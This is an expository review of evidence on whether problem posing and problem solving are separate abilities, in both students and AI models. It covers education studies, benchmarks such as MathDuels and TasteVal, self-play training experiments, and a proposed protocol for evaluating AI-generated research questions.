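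Some students had asked at least one question that went beyond the four figures, such as how many dots the tenth would have (33). In the US sample, 84% of these students drew both new figures correctly, compared with 52% of the others. In the Chinese sample, the percentages were 92% and 82%.

Cai explains the link by suggesting that a student who asks about the tenth figure may already have continued the pattern mentally, which the drawing task also required. The students' solving methods were also related to the problems they posed. Among students who worked out the new figures from the total number of dots, nearly 85% of the problems they had posed were about numbers of dots, compared with less than half for students who used other methods. The link may therefore partly reflect what each student noticed about this pattern, rather than a general ability to pose or solve.

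Cai, Moyer and colleagues (2012), in *Mathematical Problem Posing as a Measure of Curricular Effect on Students' Learning*, gave 210 eleventh graders the equations x + y = 8 and 5x + 7y = 50. The students had to solve them and write a real-life problem that they would fit. One student wrote that Jack has some nickels, worth 5 cents each, and Jenny has some groups of seven pennies. Together they have eight coins or groups, worth 50 cents. (Jack has three nickels and Jenny has five groups.)

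About 24% of the students who solved the equations (about 11 of 46) also wrote a valid problem, compared with 1% of those who didn't solve them (about 2 of 164). Solving the equations was nearly a requirement for posing a valid problem, but most students who solved them still couldn't pose one or didn't try. Only about a third of the 210 students attempted to write a problem, so the posing score also reflects willingness and familiarity with the task.

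The table expresses these results as correlations, which are this reference's own calculations from the published percentages.

| Study | Posing result | Solving result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, US students | Asked about something beyond the four figures | Drew both new figures correctly | 0.30 |
| Cai, Chinese students | Asked about something beyond the four figures | Drew both new figures correctly | 0.13 |
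| Cai and colleagues | Wrote a valid problem | Solved the equations | 0.39 |

Yes-or-no results tend to correlate less strongly with each other than finer scores do, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ones from Shenyang.

### Why the results differ

A correlation shrinks when nearly everyone does about equally well on one of the tests. In Cai's study, 85% of the Chinese students drew both figures correctly, compared with 61% of the US students, so the Chinese sample had few failures for the posing score to predict. Mathematics teachers presumably also differ less in solving ability than middle school students do, which may partly explain why Silver and Mamona found no link.

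Studying only people at the extremes of ability has the opposite effect. It makes a link easier to detect but exaggerates its strength. In 1986, for example, Ellerton compared problems written by eight high-ability and eight low-ability children, and found that the abler group's problems were more complex.

The strength of the link also depends on which scores are compared. Cai and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Cai and Hwang that found a much stronger link between posing and solving among Chinese students than among US students, the reverse of the order in the table. Chinese students who posed a greater variety of problems tended to use more abstract solving strategies. US students almost never used such strategies, so their strategy use varied too little to correlate strongly with their posing scores.

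When countries are compared, whether the group better at calculating also appears better at posing can depend on how posing is scored. In Cai's 1998 study, 70% of the Chinese students and about 30% of the US students got four calculations right. The Chinese students also posed more problems, about 7.1 each compared with 4.8. But the proportions who asked at least one question extending the pattern beyond the given figures were similar, at 32% and 28%.

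The order of the tasks can also create a link between the scores. In *Posing Mathematical Problems*, by Silver, Mamona-Downs and colleagues (1996), 53 teachers and 28 trainee teachers posed problems before trying to solve one in the same setting, and again during or after the attempt. Working on a problem can suggest new questions, so a posing score collected afterwards may partly reflect progress in solving. Cai avoided this by collecting the students' problems first. However, thinking of questions about the dots may then have helped some students draw the figures.

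Strong solvers can also find posing difficult. *Creativity and mathematical problem posing* (2013) reports that even mathematically advanced high school students had trouble posing good or novel problems. This could be because posing is a separate ability or because the students had little practice at it. Weaker students might have had even more trouble.

### One ability or two?

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations among many scores. A researcher could give students several posing tasks and several solving tasks, then check whether two abilities explain the scores clearly better than one.

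Christou, Mousoulides and colleagues (2005), in *An empirical taxonomy of problem posing processes*, tested a model of the thinking involved in posing, but they did not give a separate solving test. Their 143 sixth graders in Cyprus completed 15 posing tasks. One was to write a problem for the equation (2300 + 1100) − 790 = n. Another stated that Alex has 180 pencils and Chris has 25 more than Alex, and asked for a question with the answer 385. (How many do they have together?)

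The students did best when writing a problem for a given equation, and worst when writing one to fit a given answer or writing one freely from a story or picture. Posing tasks therefore differ in what they require, but this doesn't show whether posing and solving are different abilities. The students also had to write a solution or equation for each problem they posed, so their posing scores may have depended partly on solving.

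Psychologists have mostly compared problem finding with divergent thinking. That comparison also doesn't show whether posing and solving scores vary together, because divergent-thinking tasks, such as listing uses for a spoon, don't have a correct answer.

### Asking for a missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the one fact missing from a problem. For example, a user wants to know how many eggs Janet has left after eating one. The model has to choose from a list of questions, and the right one is how many eggs Janet had at the start.

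The benchmark includes logic puzzles, puzzles about stacking blocks, and school mathematics problems written in words or as equations. Li and colleagues also supplied the missing fact and had the models solve the completed problems. They separately tested whether the models could tell if anything was missing. The table shows rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores rather than their size.

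| Type of problem | Choosing the right question and solving | Choosing the right question and noticing that a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Planning | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics as equations | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics in words | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The correlations with solving, from 0.22 to 0.40, are low enough to suggest separate abilities. But for three of the four types of problem, choosing the right question correlated even less with noticing that a fact was missing, although both should reflect skill at asking questions. Among the pupils in Shenyang, too, two measures of posing were no more closely related to each other than posing was to solving.

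Li and colleagues also calculated these correlations from pairs of one model and one original problem, not from models' overall scores. A difficult problem can lower both scores for every model, which raises the correlation, while the noise from basing each score on only a few answers lowers it. The figures could therefore be quite different from a correlation across models.

#### The same solving ability, different questions

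Two models with similar solving scores can differ widely in how often they ask the right question. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of 4,273 of the 7,500 planning puzzles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 4,368. Gemini chose the right question for 47.3% of the puzzles, while Claude did so for only 7.5%.

Much of this gap depended on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose to 34.0%, while Gemini's stayed about the same at 46.2%.

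Li and colleagues conclude that solving ability may be necessary for asking the right question but is not enough. The planning results support the second claim, because even among the puzzles it could solve, Gemini chose the right question only 54% of the time with the original prompt.

The logic results are weaker evidence. A completed logic puzzle has a true-or-false answer, and Li and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the model got at least one completed version right. By that standard, the small model Gemma 2 2B solved 1,101 of the 1,150 puzzles, although it chose the right question for only about 0.1% of them. It could have passed many of the solving tests by guessing.

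#### How narrow the task is

Choosing a missing fact is only a small part of problem posing. The user has already set the goal, exactly one more fact is enough to reach it, and the right question is on the list. A simple program that searches up to ten steps deep chooses the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning puzzles. The task is therefore closer to solving a second puzzle than to coming up with a new problem.

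A weak correlation on QuestBench could therefore mean that two kinds of solving require different skills. The models tested are also from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better at both tasks.

### Working out the MathDuels correlation

MathDuels comes closer to testing posing because each model writes whole problems, and a model's author rating reflects how hard other models find its problems. Xu and colleagues published solver and author ratings for all 19 models. The correlations and intervals below were calculated for this report from those ratings.

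To calculate the correlation, take each model's distance from the average solver rating, 1850, and from the average author rating, 1228. Gemini-3.1-Pro-high is 364 points above average as a solver and 396 above as an author, so the product of its two distances is positive. Grok-4.20-high is 100 points above average as a solver but 208 below as an author, so its product is negative. The products for all 19 models add up to about 432,000. The squared distances add up to about 1,103,000 for the solver ratings and 474,000 for the author ratings, so the correlation is

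432,000 / √(1,103,000 × 474,000) ≈ 0.60

The rank correlation is almost the same, at 0.59. A correlation of 0.60 means that one rating accounts for about 36% of the variation in the other, which fits Xu and colleagues' description of the two abilities as partially decoupled. But with so few models, a rough 95% interval for the true correlation is 0.20 to 0.83. The correlation also depends heavily on which models are included.

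| Models included | Number of points | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.83 |
| Without Gemini-3-Flash-low | 18 | 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Without Gemini-3.1-Pro-high | 18 | 0.51 | 0.06 to 0.79 |
| Only solver ratings from 1922 to 1972 | 7 | −0.13 | −0.80 to 0.69 |
| Average of each company's models | 10 | 0.52 | −0.17 to 0.87 |
| Each company's best solver | 10 | 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.95 |

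Gemini-3-Flash-low affects the correlation most. It is by far the worst solver, 586 points below average, but its author rating is almost exactly average. Removing it raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.73, so the case for separation depends heavily on this one model. That doesn't justify leaving it out, since a model that solves badly but writes reasonably hard problems is what one would expect if the abilities were separate.

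#### A narrow range of solvers

Seven models have solver ratings between 1922 and 1972, while their author ratings range from 1020 to 1401. The correlation between their solver and author ratings is −0.13, but the solver ratings are so close that their order may be mostly noise.

Someone who compares only the leading models of a given month could have the same problem and conclude too quickly that posing and solving are unrelated. Adding several very weak models would raise the correlation, because they would probably do badly at both, but the higher correlation would not be evidence about the best models.

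#### Models that are not independent

The intervals are calculated as if each model were an independent case. But the 19 models come from only ten companies, with five from OpenAI and four from Google. Eight of the 19 are four models, each run with high and low reasoning effort. In all four pairs, the low-effort version has lower solver and author ratings, so these pairs help raise the correlation.

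Using one point per company reduces this problem, but the result then depends on how the point is chosen. Averaging each company's models gives a correlation of 0.52, while taking only its best solver gives 0.81. Neither choice is clearly right, because averaging mixes large and small models, and taking the best solver leaves out Gemini-3-Flash-low.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the ratings would make posing and solving look more separate than they are. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this. If the solver ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the author ratings 0.6, the observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.60 / √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.82. An author rating is probably less reliable than a solver rating, because it rests on about 30 problems, whereas each solver attempted about 530.

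The 0.6 is only an assumption, and Xu and colleagues' intervals suggest a higher figure. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from each author's problems and recalculating a combined rating, the average of the solver and author ratings. If all the uncertainty in the combined ratings came from the author ratings, the latter would have a reliability of about 0.87, by this reference's rough estimate. But resampling the same problems doesn't measure how much the ratings would change with different prompts or another verifier, so the reliability of a full repeat could be lower.

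The table shows how much the answer depends on this figure. The solver reliability is 0.9 throughout, which is also an assumption.

| Reliability of author ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |

The uncertainty from having only 19 models remains after the correction. With an author reliability of 0.6, the interval of 0.20 to 0.83 becomes 0.27 to more than 1, so the ratings could be measuring the same ability. If the reliabilities stay the same without Gemini-3-Flash-low, the corrected correlation is 0.99. With an author reliability of 0.87 and all 19 models, the interval is about 0.22 to 0.93. This interval seems to rule out a perfect correlation, but it would be wider if it allowed for related models.

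Running the whole contest again, with new prompts and another verifier, would replace the assumed reliabilities with measured ones.

### When the format is the same

A shared format can also inflate the correlation between two tests, as may have happened with the sixth graders in Bahrain. Chen and colleagues gave these pupils two questionnaires with very similar statements, one about posing problems and one about solving them, and the answers correlated at 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the similar wording may partly explain this, in which case the questionnaires did not measure two distinct sets of beliefs.

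In MathDuels, every problem must have a single expression as its answer. A model with a lot of training on such problems might find them easier both to write and to solve. The author rating also depends partly on solving, because an author that gives a wrong answer to its own problem can get only limited credit for it. The shared format and rules may therefore make the observed correlation of 0.60 too high. Noise may make it too low, and the reliability formula corrects only for noise.

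### What would show discriminant validity

An evaluator could separate the effects of ability and format by testing both posing and solving in two formats, within the same area of mathematics. In format A, every problem has a single answer that a program can check. In format B, every problem asks for a proof, and experts grade the proofs and rate the posed problems. The table shows three invented sets of correlations, corrected for unreliability.

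| Tests compared | If the abilities are separate | If there is one ability | If format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing A and posing B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Solving A and solving B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Posing A and solving A | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Posing B and solving B | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Posing A and solving B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Posing B and solving A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

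The pattern in the column for separate abilities would show discriminant validity. In that column, the two posing tests correlate strongly with each other despite their different formats, and much less with solving, even when the format is the same. The intervals would also have to be narrow enough to rule out the other two columns. MathDuels provides only the correlation between posing A and solving A, and its corrected value could fit any of the three columns.

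Testing more models would help, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. If 50 unrelated models gave an observed correlation of 0.60, the confidence interval would be about 0.39 to 0.75. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would change it to about 0.53 to just over 1, which still wouldn't rule out a single ability.

The evaluator would also need more problems from each model. If 30 problems give a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that 180 would give 0.9, provided that the noise comes from which problems a model happens to write. Asking each model for 150 more problems is fairly easy, but finding 50 unrelated models would be much harder, since the 19 in MathDuels came from only ten companies.

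## Changing one ability while holding the other fixed

Finding 50 unrelated models would be hard, but an experiment needs far fewer. Researchers can train one model, or one class of students, to pose better problems and then test whether solving ability changes too. This would show whether improving one skill improves the other, which a correlation across models can't show.

### Teaching students to pose problems

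Educators have run such experiments for decades, mostly to find out whether posing problems helps students learn mathematics. A meta-analysis of 21 of these experiments from 1990 to 2019 found an average benefit of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had posing lessons did about as well as a student at the 74th percentile without them. *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners’ Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes* (Ran, Cai and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies from 2002 to 2024 and found a benefit of 0.53 standard deviations, or about the 70th percentile.

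The 0.64 average combines effects on solving, posing, attitudes and general achievement in mathematics. Solving skills improved, so some of the benefit carried over from posing to solving. The best summary of the effect on posing itself is *Enhancing mathematical problem posing competence* (Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides, 2024), which pools a different set of 26 studies and finds a medium-sized benefit. These averages come from different lessons and students, so comparing them would not show whether posing lessons improve posing more than solving.

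Some of the studies on posing also had no control group. They tested the same people before and after the lessons, and people who have never posed a problem may do better the second time just because the task is familiar. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average effects of 0.31 in studies without a control group and 0.12 in studies with one.

Even if a well-controlled study found that posing lessons improve solving, it would not show that posing and solving are the same ability. Students in posing lessons often have to check that their problems work, which is practice at solving. Ran and colleagues found larger benefits when the lessons included example problems, and students can also learn solving methods from those examples.

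A better experiment would compare two kinds of lessons. If the posing and solving tests measure a single ability, every lesson that improves it should raise the two scores in the same ratio. The table shows invented gains, in standard deviations.

| Lessons | Gain in posing | Gain in solving | Posing gain ÷ solving gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If there are two abilities* | | | |
| Posing lessons | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
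| Solving lessons | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| *If there is one ability* | | | |
| Posing lessons | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Solving lessons | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.8 |

Lessons in problem posing would improve solving whether posing and solving are one ability or two, so the meta-analyses are consistent with both possibilities. If the ratio of posing gains to solving gains differed between kinds of lessons, that would be evidence of two abilities, provided that the lessons didn't simply prepare students for the format of one test.

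### Reducing how much a model reasons

Developers can change a model's performance without retraining it by limiting how much it reasons before it answers. Xu and colleagues entered four models in MathDuels at both high and low reasoning effort. The table shows how far each rating fell at low effort. The falls and ratios were calculated for this report from the published ratings.

| Model | Fall in solver rating | Fall in author rating | Solver fall ÷ author fall |
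|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 680 | 175 | 3.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 417 | 416 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 310 | 158 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 354 | 127 | 2.8 |

Three of the four solver ratings fell much further than the author ratings did. The two ratings are built differently, so a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other, and the larger drops don't necessarily mean that reasoning matters more for solving than for posing.

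More than a third of the problems were solved by every solver, and making one of them easier would barely change its estimated difficulty. A model could therefore write much easier problems without its author rating falling much.

Low effort can also lower the author rating by weakening the model's solving, because a model that reasons less will probably get more of its own problems wrong and may get less credit for them.

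Comparing the models with one another partly avoids the difference in scales. Gemini-3-Flash lost 263 more solver points than Gemini-3.1-Pro but 241 fewer author points. A single ability would not normally produce this pattern, but the pattern could be mostly noise. If all the uncertainty in the combined ratings comes from the author ratings, the 241-point difference is uncertain by about 240 points in either direction.

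### Choosing experiments for a fixed coder

Another way to isolate a skill is to have a separate agent do everything else. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn give a model an AI research problem and let it decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the experiment code and reports the results, so the tested models' programming skills should make little difference.

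One sample task, which the researchers published but did not use, is to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) for training a small language model in nine languages. The available text ranges from 12 million tokens of Zulu to 1.47 billion of Mandarin. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of unfiltered text, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. Later experiments can test whether removing spam or changing the shares improves on that result.

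The benchmark has eight tasks, each limited to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour result gets a score of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first among 20 models with an average of 2.30, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead was smaller in the quality of the final results, where it averaged 1.14 on a scale that gives a naive solution 0 and the best expert 1.

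Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether separating the roles had lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it chose experiments for the coding agent and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They ran this check only on Opus 4.8, and the coding agent was also based on Opus 4.8. Repeating the benchmark with a different coding agent would show whether some models' experiments happen to suit Opus 4.8.

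TasteVal measures only part of problem posing. Jaffe and Sherburn supply the overall question, and they say the benchmark doesn't cover picking problems worth solving. The model does choose smaller questions, such as whether filtering the Zulu text helps, but it can use its score to judge whether the answer was useful. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's average fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, but it would make sense if choosing experiments is harder without a clear goal.

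Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, got less impressive results in biology. They collected 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked for the next step. The best two agents, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints that pointed out part of the problem showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. These hints don't change what an agent knows, so an improvement suggests that it had trouble noticing what mattered. But the criteria depend on what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea could lose marks.

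*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* comes closer to showing one skill improving without the other. Hall and Myers had 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed paper by the political scientist James Snyder and judged separately which design would better answer its own question and which proposal would teach them more about an important question.

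GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, while almost all the 2026 models' designs beat Snyder's. The 2026 models' questions still mostly lost, but the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions, and ratings that noisy could hide a real improvement.

### Training one model to propose and solve

In self-play, a language model writes problems in one role and solves them in another. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and usually rewards the proposer for problems that are valid and hard enough. Developers often train only one role to see how much the other contributes. This is close to the experiment needed to test whether posing and solving are separate abilities.

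*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train models to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts it can turn into a question. To check the question, the solver first tries to answer it from the documents the proposer found. If it succeeds, the solver makes new attempts with only the search engine. The proposer's reward is the share of these new attempts that fail.

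The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, answered questions correctly on seven outside tests. The averages for the two types of question were calculated for this reference.

| Role trained | Simple questions (3 tests) | Multi-step questions (4 tests) | All 7 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.2% | 36.5% | 41.5% |
| Solver only | 53.3% | 37.4% | 44.2% |
| Proposer only | 57.3% | 30.0% | 41.7% |
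| Both | 60.0% | 41.6% | 49.5% |

Training only the solver helped a little, but the solver was soon answering about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions. Its scores on two of the outside tests then began to fall. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the solver had adapted too closely to one kind of question.

Training only the proposer raised the scores on simple questions even more, but lowered them on multi-step questions. Most of that drop came from one test with just 125 questions, where the score fell from 51.2% to 32.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the proposer learned to use the search engine better, which also helps with simple questions. Practice at posing can therefore affect solving through a skill that both tasks require. But all seven tests measured solving, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the model became at posing.

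Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also measured one aspect of posing in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their model wrote and solved optimization problems, such as how a factory should divide its machine time to earn the most profit. It averaged 81.6% on six outside benchmarks with both roles trained, 75.1% with only the solver trained and 69.1% with only the proposer trained.

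To assess posing, Jiang and colleagues counted how often the model wrote a valid problem along with code that solved it. Training only the solver improved this score. But writing code that solves a problem is a solving skill, so the improvement doesn't show that the model was choosing better problems.

The two roles also shared weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training one role also changed the other, and the researchers couldn't hold either fixed. Using a separate model for each role would avoid this.

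Other projects found smaller benefits from training the proposer. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), leaving the proposer untrained reduced the model's average score by 1.4 points. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports a drop of 3.2 points after researchers stopped updating both the proposer and the solver that provided its feedback. According to *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), an untrained proposer's questions stop becoming harder and more varied, so the solver soon stops improving.

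These results show that better problems can produce a better solver, but not whether posing and solving problems are the same skill. The rewards don't show this either. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes the proposer as maximizing difficulty and the solver as maximizing success, but one ability could serve both goals.

Self-play suggests a useful way to score posing. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that equally difficult problems can differ in how much a solver learns from them. Its method favours problems that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems. This improved average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics compared with rewarding difficulty.

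An evaluator could use the same idea to compare proposers while holding the solver fixed. Each proposer would write the same number of problems, and the evaluator would train an identical copy of one solver on each set. The proposer whose solver improved most on an outside test would get the highest score. This would measure how well a system poses training exercises, which may be weak evidence of how well it poses research questions.

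### Crossing every poser with every solver

Suppose two AI systems each pose research questions and carry out the research, and experts score the finished work out of 100. The first system's projects average 60 and the second's average 30. The evaluator wants to know how much of the 30-point gap comes from the questions.

To change one ability while holding the other fixed, a crossed design has each of two systems work on the other's questions as well as its own. The first system is A when it poses and X when it solves, and the second is B when it poses and Y when it solves.

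| | Solver X | Solver Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from A | 60 | 40 |
| Questions from B | 50 | 30 |

The systems score 60 and 30 on their own questions, a gap of 30 points. Both solvers score 10 points higher on A's questions than on B's, and X scores 20 points higher than Y on either set of questions. Posing therefore accounts for 10 points of the gap and solving for the other 20. This split can't be worked out from the systems' scores on their own questions alone.

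The calculation works because the advantage of A's questions doesn't depend on the solver. Now suppose that Y scores only 20 on A's questions.

| | Solver X | Solver Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from A | 60 | 20 |
| Questions from B | 50 | 30 |

A's questions are now 10 points better than B's for solver X but 10 points worse for solver Y. Perhaps A poses questions that only a strong solver can handle. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the questions depends on the solver.

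The gap between the two systems on their own questions is still 30 points, but there is no longer a single correct way to divide it between posing and solving. Solver Y scores 30 on B's questions. Switching to solver X raises the score to 50, and then switching to A's questions raises it to 60, so posing appears to add 10 points. Switching the questions first lowers the score to 20, and then switching the solver raises it to 60, so posing appears to subtract 10 points.

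Averaging the two answers gives a posing effect of zero, which would hide that A is the better source of questions for X but the worse one for Y. The evaluator should instead report a posing score for each solver. Someone who plans to have X do the research needs only the score for X.

A system might also do unusually well on its own questions, for example because it can guess what its own vague wording meant. With two systems, the evaluator can't tell whether this is happening or A's questions just suit a strong solver. With three or more, the evaluator can predict each system's score on its own questions from the other pairings of question writer and solver, then check whether the actual score is higher. In MathDuels, each model attempts every other model's problems but not its own.

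A large crossed study would be expensive. If five systems each pose 20 questions and all five pursue every question, the evaluator needs 500 projects. These would cost about $141,000 at $282 each, the average for an Opus 5.5 run in TasteVal, or about $4.6 million at $9,123 each, the average for TasteVal's human experts.

Even 20 questions per poser may not be enough to detect an interaction. Suppose individual project scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the two-system example, the average difference between A's and B's questions would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the interaction by about 18. The interaction in the second table is 20 points, so the study would only just detect it.

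### A protocol for research questions

The following steps are for evaluating AI systems that propose their own research questions. The cheaper checks come first because research projects are hardly worth paying for if the posing scores are unreliable.

1. Decide what the questions are for and what will count as a good outcome, such as expert ratings of the finished research. Record both before any system generates a question.
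2. Give every system the same papers or data, instructions, computing budget and number of questions to submit. Have human researchers do the same task for comparison. To test whether the systems notice problems unprompted, add some jobs that don't ask for questions.
3. Save the questions with a date, remove any proposed methods or claims about their importance, and have one editor put them all in the same plain style without changing their meaning.
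4. Look for questions that already have answers or that fail because of careless wording. Give these a score of zero and report how many came from each system.
5. Have several experts rate the remaining questions without knowing their source, using separate scores for qualities such as novelty and importance. Repeat the process with new material and new raters. If the two sets of scores don't agree well, improve the task or the ratings before continuing.
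6. Test the systems on problems in the same field that other people have posed. Compare the posing and solving scores, and correct the correlation for unreliability.
7. Choose a random sample of questions from each system, including some with low ratings. Have every system pursue all of them with the same budget, and have experts judge the results without knowing who posed or solved what. This provides the data for the crossed design and also shows whether the ratings from step 5 predicted the outcomes.
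8. Train one copy of a system to pose better questions and another to solve problems better, and keep a third copy unchanged. Have the same outside solver pursue the questions from all three, and test their solving on the same set of outside problems. Compare the ratios of the gains, as with the two kinds of lessons. Repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same training can give different results.
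9. After a year or more, check what happened to the questions that nobody pursued in step 7. Have researchers investigate a few that still have no answer.

Someone who only wants to choose a system that suggests research questions can skip step 8, which tests whether posing and solving are separate abilities.
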